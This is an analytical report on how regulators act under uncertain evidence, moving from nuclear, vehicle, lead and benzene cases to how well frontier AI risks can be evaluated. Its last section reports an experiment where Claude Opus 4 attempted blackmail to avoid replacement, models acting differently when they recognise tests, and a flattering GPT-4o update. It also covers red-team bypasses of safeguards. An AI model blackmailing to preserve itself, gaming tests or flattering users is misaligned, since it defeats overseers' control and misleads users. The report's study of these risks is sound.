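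Participants in the 1973 hearing also largely missed the effect of hydrogen. Tests in the early 1980s showed that cladding containing more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen could become brittle even when oxidation was below 17%. Fuel that has spent a long time in a reactor can reach that level. In 2014 the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed criteria that would account for hydrogen and apply to every type of cladding. In July 2026 the regulation, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, still covered only zircaloy and a related alloy, according to the eCFR, an unofficial online edition of federal regulations.

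US companies now want to keep fuel in reactors longer, which makes the original experiments less relevant. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026) found in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* that the main tests on fuel used this long heated it by 5°C per second, a rate researchers took from early studies of brittleness. Fuel in a real accident would not heat up that way, so the results may not apply to every accident.

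### Antilock brakes on trucks

A loaded truck needs far more road than a car to make an emergency stop, and if its wheels lock it may skid or jackknife. In June 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed Standard 121, which would require trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 miles per hour within 217 feet on a dry road. They would also have to stay in a 12-foot lane and not lock any wheel for more than a moment.

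The Ninth Circuit's *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) describes what followed. To stop trucks as quickly as the standard required, manufacturers had to put much stronger brakes on the front axle. Most manufacturers then needed an antilock system, a small computer that releases the brake for an instant when a wheel begins to lock. NHTSA insisted that the standard did not require antilock, but the court found that in practice it did. The systems added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of a truck.

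NHTSA postponed the standard several times, once explicitly to allow longer tests in working fleets, and it took effect for trucks in March 1975. Some prototypes had met it easily, but mass-produced trucks had serious problems. Radio interference could make the antilock system malfunction. Warning lights flashed constantly, or stayed dark when the system had failed, and some drivers disconnected them. If the antilock system failed, the powerful front brakes could lock the wheels or pull the truck to one side.

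The freight company Consolidated Freightways found that 65% of the antilock devices it checked on its new trailers malfunctioned. It later found faults in 48% of the trailers it surveyed, and General Motors reported that 59% of the systems it spot-checked did not work. The samples were small, and all came from companies with an interest in the outcome. But NHTSA had little evidence of its own. It had done no compliance testing in the standard's first year and had tested only three complete tractor-trailers that summer. If a fault affects one truck in ten, a test of three trucks will miss it 73% of the time.

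NHTSA responded by repeatedly increasing the maximum allowed stopping distance, which reached 293 feet in 1976. The new limit required about a quarter less braking force than the original 217 feet and let manufacturers weaken the front brakes, but the antilock systems still failed.

In April 1978 the court held that the standard had been "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect." It agreed that trucks needed better brakes and that antilock, once perfected, would provide them, but it said NHTSA had to ensure that its rule did not make the roads more dangerous. The court struck down the 60-mph stopping distances and suspended the antilock requirement until NHTSA had convincing evidence that the systems were reliable in use. The rest of the standard remained in effect, as NHTSA's chief counsel confirmed in Levin (1978), *FMVSS Interpretation*.

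The second time, NHTSA tested antilock brakes in ordinary use before requiring them. From the late 1980s it followed 200 tractors with newer antilock systems for about two years, and it later followed 50 trailers. A trial with 200 trucks has an 87% chance of revealing a fault that affects one truck in a hundred. In 1995 NHTSA again required antilock brakes, on new tractors from 1997 and on trailers and other air-braked vehicles from 1998.

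The second mandate has lasted, although its benefits look modest. In a 2010 evaluation, NHTSA estimated that antilock brakes on tractors prevented about 3% of crashes. Its estimate for fatal crashes was 2%, too small to distinguish from no effect. One petitioner asked NHTSA to drop the requirement, arguing that the agency's data showed an increase in fatal crashes, but NHTSA rejected the request in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*.

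Truck brakes are the best example here of a requirement that should have waited. People understood the hazard, which was that trucks took too long to stop, but they didn't know enough about the remedy. A driver whose brakes pull to one side may be worse off than one with weak brakes. Still, the delay left trucks without effective antilock brakes for two more decades. Requiring a large fleet trial in 1972 might have shortened that time considerably.

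### How often do early warnings prove false?

Opponents of precaution have compiled long lists of alarms they consider unfounded. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 such cases for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They gathered the cases from published work and interviews with regulatory specialists, then compared each with the current evidence.

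Hansen and Tickner found only four cases in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that did not exist. One was the 1976 US vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others concerned the sweetener saccharin, the safety of irradiated food for consumers, and a maize disease. In many of the other cases they examined, they judged that the risk was real or that scientists had not yet settled the question. In others, regulators had never acted on the warning or had replaced one risk with another.

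The agency's chapter *More or less precaution?* says much of the opposition to precaution comes from vested interests and from scientists who demand very strong evidence. But a neutral reader could also object to how Hansen and Tickner's review counted false alarms. They did not count an alarm as false while the science was unsettled, and it can take decades to show that something is harmless. They also did not count a rule as a false alarm if the risk was real but tiny and the rule enormously expensive, though critics often complain about such rules.

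The review is good evidence that lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it can't show how often early warnings are wrong, because four out of 88 is a share of the *alleged* false alarms. To estimate that rate, a researcher would need a list of all warnings, including forgotten ones.

Famous cases are a poor substitute for such a list. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 early warnings, of which 100 concern real hazards, regulators act on half of each group, and their rules always work.

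| | Real hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators acted | 50 disasters prevented | 450 needless rules |
| Regulators did not act | 50 disasters | 450 forgotten warnings |

A historian who studies the 50 disasters will find that a correct early warning preceded each one, although nine out of ten warnings were false. A critic who collects rules for hazards that never caused a disaster will find 500. Fifty of those rules prevented a disaster, but the critic cannot tell them from the needless ones.

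The European Environment Agency's case studies mostly resemble the historian's sample. The Nature Institute describes them as cases in which people received early warnings and took no preventive action, although PreventionWeb notes that five show the benefits of responding quickly. Rules that fail are also easier to study. Standard 121, a brake rule, left such a detailed record because manufacturers sued, and it would have attracted much less attention if it had worked from the first day.

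### Why some early rules were easier to correct

NIH could relax its guidelines quickly partly because containment was easy to reverse. A scientist whose experiment moved from P3 to P2 could use a different room. The guidelines were also conditions on funding, so NIH could change them without asking Congress. If one of the 1977 bills had written the containment levels into law, each change might have needed another vote. NIH had also allowed most experiments to continue, so scientists kept producing evidence about the hazard, which they couldn't have done under a ban.

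The AEC put most of its caution into a list of separate assumptions. Researchers could test each one separately, such as the decay heat figure or the oxidation equation, and an owner could adopt a better model without rebuilding the plant. But the experiments were expensive, and some owners had little to gain from a new analysis. Around 2000, most cooling evaluations still followed Appendix K, according to an NRC staff paper.

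Standard 121 was much harder to undo because manufacturers had redesigned their trucks around it. One told NHTSA that it had needed 40,000 new part numbers. When a court suspended the standard for two weeks in January 1976, manufacturers immediately started building trucks without antilock, according to Commercial Motor's *Chaos in USA*. The Supreme Court then reinstated the standard, and nobody was sure whether those trucks were legal. A letter from NHTSA shows that, after the Paccar ruling, one owner asked through his senator whether the government would repay him for his faulty system.

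Who would benefit from a correction also matters. Biologists wanted to do their experiments, utilities wanted to sell more power, and truck makers wanted to avoid the cost of new brakes, so each group had a reason to collect evidence that a rule was too strict. Few people had such a reason to show that the cladding limits were too weak. The NRC relaxed the cooling calculations 14 years after the 1974 rule, but it had not finished tightening the cladding limits more than 40 years after researchers reported the hydrogen problem.

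## How much evidence does the law require before a regulator acts?

In the United States, how much evidence a regulator needs depends mainly on the statute that gives it power. A law that lets an agency act against a danger requires less proof than one that lets it act only against a harm. Some laws make companies prove that their products are safe. European courts and the World Trade Organization (WTO) apply more general rules about acting on incomplete evidence.

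### Lead in gasoline

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare." In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high doses and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. The companies that made the additives said no one had shown harm from exhaust fumes.

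Proof that lead from cars caused harm was hard to get because people also absorb lead from food, and some children eat flaking paint. Researchers couldn't find an unexposed group for comparison, and they couldn't ethically give people lead to test its effects. Any harm from low doses might take a lifetime to appear, and cars had emitted lead at 1970s levels for at most 20 years.

In December 1974 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, set the lead limits aside. Its opinion, published the next month, required factual support for a finding that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The full court reheard the case under the same statute and on the same evidence,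 and upheld the limits by five votes to four in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that the EPA had to show a "significant risk of harm," but not that harm had happened or was even probable, because a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. He judged danger by probability and severity together, so a small chance of a grave harm could justify a rule. He thought Congress did want proof of actual harm before the EPA started under another section of the same Act, which covered pollutants that have an "adverse effect" on health.

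The majority also let the EPA consider lead from all sources together. Suppose food gives a child 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and exhaust fumes add another 30. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but symptoms can appear at 60. If the EPA had to judge each source separately, it could almost never act.

Wright allowed the agency to rely on trends, imperfect data and suspected links, but not on "hunches or wild guesses." The agency had to explain its reasoning, and judges had to study the evidence closely enough to understand that reasoning. Congress endorsed this approach in 1977 by changing the test to whether pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

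### Benzene in the workplace

Workers who breathe a lot of benzene, an industrial chemical, have an increased risk of leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Nearly all the evidence came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 ppm. Dow Chemical had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and those three had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. But the researchers suspected that other chemicals might be responsible.

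OSHA relied mainly on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. It assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the limit would benefit about 35,000 workers and that the equipment alone would cost $266 million.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, five of the nine US Supreme Court justices rejected OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. The statute authorized rules "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, so OSHA could regulate only significant risks. The agency had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was more likely than not to pose such a risk. Only two other justices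 joined the part of his opinion on the burden of proof, but OSHA and the lower courts have treated it as the test ever since.

As a rough guide, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water is not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. OSHA didn't have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

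OSHA might have met this test with an industry witness's estimate, which it had rejected, that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. At that rate, 15 workers would die over a 45-year career, or one in 2,000, and many of the 30,000 breathed far less than 10 ppm. In 1987 OSHA set the 1 ppm limit again, this time with its own estimate of the risk, and the limit is still in force.

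The Benzene test is therefore closer to the lead ruling than the outcomes suggest. Both required a significant risk, but the EPA had assessed the risk from lead, whereas OSHA had relied on a presumption. The NRC's backfit test is stricter than either, because the agency must normally show that the benefits of a new requirement justify its cost.

Stevens also said that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests below the exposure limit, to check whether the limit was right. This later mattered in cottonseed mills. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that medical experts had unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to gather evidence for an accurate estimate of the risk. OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify stricter exposure limits, but it kept the health checks, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in 1987. A regulator can therefore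 require employers to study a hazard even when it has too little evidence to make them install protection.

### Predictions about nuclear waste

When the NRC licensed reactors in the 1970s, it had to consider the environmental effects of their waste. It told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would have no significant effect, although nobody had yet built a permanent storage site. The D.C. Circuit struck down this assumption. According to *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983), Judge David Bazelon faulted the NRC for not letting the boards consider the uncertainty.

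In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), all eight participating Supreme Court justices voted to reverse a lower court that had rejected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant environmental impact. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The commission had openly acknowledged the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis.

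Courts give this kind of deference whether an agency predicts harm or predicts none. Judges upheld the EPA's prediction that lead would cause harm and the NRC's prediction that stored waste would not. People who think an agency has dismissed a hazard too early may therefore find it as hard to win in court as companies that think it has acted too early.

The Supreme Court drew on *Baltimore Gas* again in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over a proposed oil railway in Utah. The Court told judges to defer to an agency's predictions about environmental effects and to its decisions about how far to investigate them.

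### When uncertainty excuses inaction

In 2003 the EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It said it had no authority to do so and that, even if it did, regulating would be unwise at that time. It cited scientific uncertainty, existing voluntary programs and the president's negotiations with developing countries.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority held that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, and that the EPA's reasons for refusing to regulate them had to concern whether they endangered health or welfare, which diplomacy and voluntary programs did not. The EPA could not refuse because of "some residual uncertainty" in the science. It had to say that the uncertainty was "so profound" that it couldn't make a reasoned judgment.

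The EPA had also pointed out that Congress kept passing laws to support climate research. The majority did not take this to mean that Congress wanted regulators to wait, because research and regulation complement each other.

Justice Antonin Scalia, one of the four dissenters on the Supreme Court, objected that the ruling left the agency only one acceptable reason to delay a judgment, when other reasons might also be reasonable. He seems to have read the majority's test accurately, but the test is less demanding than it sounds because the majority set no deadline and left the EPA considerable freedom over the timing and content of any rule. The majority also based its decision on the wording of one statute, so an agency with a looser mandate may have more room to wait.

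On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Its main argument was that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). If that is right, the EPA doesn't need to show that the science is too uncertain. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points to possible tension with the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Health and environmental groups and a coalition of state and local governments sued, and their cases were pending in June.

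The government has taken a different position in a Supreme Court case over whether Boulder, Colorado, can sue oil companies for climate damage. There it argues that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA the country's primary regulator of greenhouse gases. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental lawyers say the government can't hold both positions.

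### What Loper Bright changed

For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. Where Congress has given an agency discretion over policy, judges ask only whether the agency acted arbitrarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*.

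If the lead case came up today, judges would not give the EPA's reading of "will endanger" the "great deference" it received in 1976, although Wright also thought the words plainly meant what the EPA said. They would still defer to the agency's assessment of the blood tests. The loss of deference on legal questions matters more when an agency applies an old statute to a new hazard. An agency that regulated AI models under a product safety law would get no deference on whether the law covers them. If the law clearly covered them, judges should still defer to the agency's technical judgment about what the test results mean.

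In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld a limit on fine soot that the EPA had tightened after reassessing the evidence. The agency had left the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2020, then lowered it to 9 in 2024. Industry groups argued that the EPA had no authority to reopen the 2020 decision, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). After the change of president, the EPA itself asked the court to throw out the stricter limit because the agency had not considered costs. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, notes that the ruling prevented the EPA from dropping the limit without following the normal repeal procedure.

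### Antibiotics in European animal feed

In December 1998 national ministers in the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics used to make farm animals grow faster. Pfizer alone produced one of them, virginiamycin. Officials feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, which could make related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

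In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer. It held that authorities can take a precautionary measure if the data available at the time adequately support the existence of a risk, even if scientists haven't fully proved that the risk is real or how serious it is. But authorities can't base a measure on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically.

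Authorities must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. Politicians then decide how much risk is acceptable, but they can't insist on zero risk. They may depart from their scientific committee's conclusion if they explain why and use evidence of comparable quality. The Council had done so, relying partly on a Danish experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria inside living rats.

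The Council had told the European Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, using new research and a program to monitor resistance in animals. The EU later extended the ban, and since 2006 it has barred farmers from using any antibiotic to promote growth.

### Provisional measures in trade law

The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) covers trade rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. A government must normally base such rules on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures, with four conditions:

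- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the measure on the pertinent information it has.
- It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective risk assessment.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

Japan failed to meet the last two in a dispute with the United States that ended in 1999. It kept out American apples, cherries and other fruit because of the codling moth, whose larvae feed inside the fruit. It would admit fumigated fruit, but exporters had to prove separately for each variety, even of the same fruit, that the treatment worked.

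The WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for evidence on the main question of whether fumigation works differently on different varieties. Japan had also not reviewed the rule in the four years since the agreement took effect, although the evidence would have been fairly easy to collect. How long a government may reasonably take to review a rule depends partly on how hard the evidence is to get.

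In a 2003 dispute over Japan's rules against an apple disease, the Appellate Body added that scientific uncertainty alone doesn't trigger Article 5.7; the evidence must be too thin for an adequate risk assessment. A government may then act provisionally, whereas under *Massachusetts v. EPA*, similarly thin evidence allows the EPA to refrain from acting.

### An AI rule under the Benzene and Pfizer tests

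Suppose an agency wants developers to add safeguards to any AI model that could help novices make a biological weapon. Its main evidence is a trial in which 40 novices attempt a harmless stand-in task. Nine of the 20 who use an AI model succeed, compared with five of the 20 who work without one.

Most scientists would call this result inconclusive, because it is compatible with anything from a 9-point fall in the success rate to a 49-point rise. But the Benzene test requires only that a finding be more likely than not. If the trial were the only evidence, the odds that the model helps would be about ten to one, so the trial's small size is not the agency's biggest problem.

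Its harder task is to show that the risk is significant. Suppose officials assume that ten people a year would seriously attempt an attack, that one in 1,000 would succeed without the model, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. If the model raises the chance of success by the same proportion as in the trial, it adds an expected 0.008 successful attacks and 80 deaths a year, far more than the two deaths every six years in the industry's benzene estimate. But in a country of 330 million, each person's added risk over 45 years is only about one in 90,000, well below Stevens's one in 1,000. The agency would have to persuade judges to consider total deaths as well as individual risk. It would also have to defend its assumptions about the number of attempts and the success rate without the model, which a capability evaluation doesn't measure.

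The Pfizer test is easier to meet with the same evidence. The trial provides scientific data that point to a risk, and in Pfizer the Council didn't have to show that virginiamycin had already left any patient untreatable. The agency would still need a careful expert assessment and a proportionate rule.

| Evidence for requiring safeguards | Benzene test | Pfizer test |
|---|---|---|
| An argument that capable models might help attackers, with no trial | Fails | Fails |
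| The trial, with no estimate of the wider risk | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| The trial and a reasoned estimate of the wider risk | Could pass | Passes |

These verdicts assume that the safeguards work. If the safeguards were as unreliable as the truck brakes in Paccar, a court could still strike down the rule. A rule that only required developers to run the trial and report the results would be more likely to pass the Benzene test, because Stevens accepted monitoring as a way to check an agency's assumptions.

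### Duties that a legislature sets itself

A legislature doesn't have to meet the Benzene test. When Congress listed 189 air pollutants in 1990, it didn't have to prove that each one posed a significant risk, and state legislatures have set duties for AI developers in the same way. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that an ordinary economic law can rest on rational speculation without supporting evidence. Judges examine some laws more closely, including those that restrict or compel speech, and AI developers could object that a duty to publish risk assessments compels speech. The SPS Agreement applies to statutes as well as agency rules, but it doesn't cover AI safety.

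Legislatures can also place the burden of proof on companies, as Stevens noted in the Benzene case. A 2009 law requires companies that want to sell a new tobacco product in the United States to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that doing so is appropriate for protecting public health. The FDA rejected applications for flavored e-cigarette liquids because the companies had too little evidence that the benefits to adult smokers outweighed the risk of attracting young people. The companies argued that the FDA had misled them about which studies it would accept and had unfairly changed its evidence requirements. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument that the requirements had unfairly changed, but it sent a separate issue back to the lower court.

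## How mature is the science of evaluating frontier AI?

Researchers can measure an AI model's abilities fairly well when a computer can check the results, as in software or mathematics. They have much more trouble showing whether those abilities would help someone cause harm, whether safeguards would stop a determined attacker, or whether the model will behave in use as it did in testing. These gaps left Anthropic unable to tell whether its models had crossed the company's own thresholds. In late 2026, they also led OpenAI and Anthropic to argue over whether a simpler measurement could serve as a limit.

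### Getting a model to do its best

Evaluators see only what a model does under the conditions they set. A model may not show its full ability until they write better instructions, supply software tools or allow more attempts. Researchers call this work elicitation, and it can change results greatly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, which runs the test.

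*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw the records that existed at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The two best agents met only about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. But when given a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The right amount of elicitation therefore depends on whose misuse the evaluator is worried about, since a trained biologist might be able to write that hint but a novice probably couldn't.

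Developers don't always draw out a model's full capabilities when they test it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that in some evaluations it had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much.

A model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence about its abilities than a success, which proves that it can do the task. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in every 50 attempts on average. An evaluator who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one.

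Evaluation is strongest where success is easy to recognize and the test closely resembles the real task. Evaluators can tell whether a program runs correctly or whether an agent has broken into a practice network, and they can repeat such tests thousands of times and compare models. Evidence about hacking ability is therefore better than evidence about biological weapons, although a practice network may lack the alert defenders of a real one.

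### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. In one comparison, untrained people using a model were about four times as accurate on such tests as people without one, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

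Asking a model questions about laboratory work is an indirect way to test whether it could help someone do that work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct test, in which novices act out the main steps of an attack with and without a model. The difference in their success rates is the model's "uplift".

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the participants produced a harmless virus that carries a gene for a glowing protein. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic,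 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods, and the staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

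The models may have made a difference that the trial failed to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people finished than they expected. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group finished, that interval is compatible with a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% in the group with models.

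The researchers combined results from all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but weaker than the main comparison would have been, because the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial.

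Models that beat virologists on written tests gave novices little help in the lab, and Hong and colleagues suggest this was because many of the novices didn't know how to use them. Forty percent never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the conversations for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models also helped little because they often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 answered more accurately.

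If novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, a better adviser might not help them much. If they failed because they followed bad advice, the result was already out of date when Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis in November 2026.

A trial this long doesn't fit into the few days or weeks that companies typically have between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, which is not much for an AI company, but it also took a team of four more than a year. The METR researcher who helped run it proposes about two such trials a year, to check whether the quick tests that companies run before each release can be trusted. In the meantime, a company would have to be able to tighten safeguards on a model it had already released, which isn't possible once people have downloaded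 the model itself.

The trial also left out people who already know biology. A model that does little for a beginner might still save an expert months of work. Experts are harder to recruit, and there is no obvious way to score an attempt at designing something new.

### Do the safeguards hold?

Evaluators test safeguards by asking people to break them. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, which are separate AI models that look for dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-written attacks on a model from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic invited the public to try to break the safeguard in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels.

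The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found a general way past the safeguards of every system they tested. This took them about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Testers can therefore measure how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard and whether safeguards are improving, but they can't show that no weakness remains. Nobody knows how many hours of effort would deter a real attacker.

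Stronger safeguards exist mainly for the most dangerous topics, and not every company has them. In the comparison of written biology tests, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used to cause harm.

### Does behavior in tests predict behavior in use?

A test of behavior is only useful if the model would act the same way outside it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92.

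A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment by Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company that was about to replace it and had access to compromising information about an executive. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers didn't control what the model concluded, so something else about those cases might explain part of the gap. Even so, a low rate of bad behavior in a test is hard to interpret if the model recognized the test.

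The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

Tests can also miss a problem because none of them measures it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and that users who tried the update beforehand had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so better elicitation would not have helped.

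One case can't show how often pre-release tests miss something. To find out, researchers would need developers' predictions for each model, recorded before release, and a count of what then went wrong in use. Published incidents, like famous disasters, are a poor substitute because nobody publishes a list of the problems that tests correctly predicted would not occur.

### Better on severity than on frequency

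A regulator who wants to know how much danger a model adds needs more than an evaluation of the model.

| What the regulator needs to know | What evaluators could say in 2026 |
|---|---|
| How severe could the harm be? | A good deal about coding and hacking ability, much less about long physical tasks |
| How often would someone attempt it? | Very little, because this depends on people rather than on the model |
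| What is vulnerable? | Little, because capability tests don't examine hospitals, laboratories or power grids |
| Do the safeguards work? | How much effort it takes to break them, but not whether they are secure |

Suppose the number of people who would seriously attempt a biological attack each year could be anywhere from 1 to 100. That hundredfold range would add far more uncertainty to an estimate of total harm than the range for uplift in the wet-lab trial, where the highest plausible value was about 3.5 times the lowest. Even a perfect trial would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Researchers can estimate the frequency of solar storms from magnetic records, but they have no comparable record of attempts to misuse AI for mass killing, and nobody should want to wait for enough attempts to create one.

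Better evaluations are still worth having. If a trial showed that a model gives novices no help, the number who might try would hardly matter.

### How Anthropic's thresholds fared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect in May 2025, required stronger safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The ASL-3 safeguards were meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to stop thieves from copying the model.

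The company activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 that month because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. In a small trial described in the model's system card, people who used Opus 4 to help plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Toxicologists also respond to uncertainty with added protection when they divide an acceptable animal dose by 100.

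By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive wet-lab trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company said evaluation science was not developed enough to give "dispositive answers".

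Anthropic could still protect its own models, since the ASL-3 safeguards turned out to be affordable. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Admitting that it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the threshold was much less persuasive.

A second threshold concerned AI that can do AI research. Anthropic had originally asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but said ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

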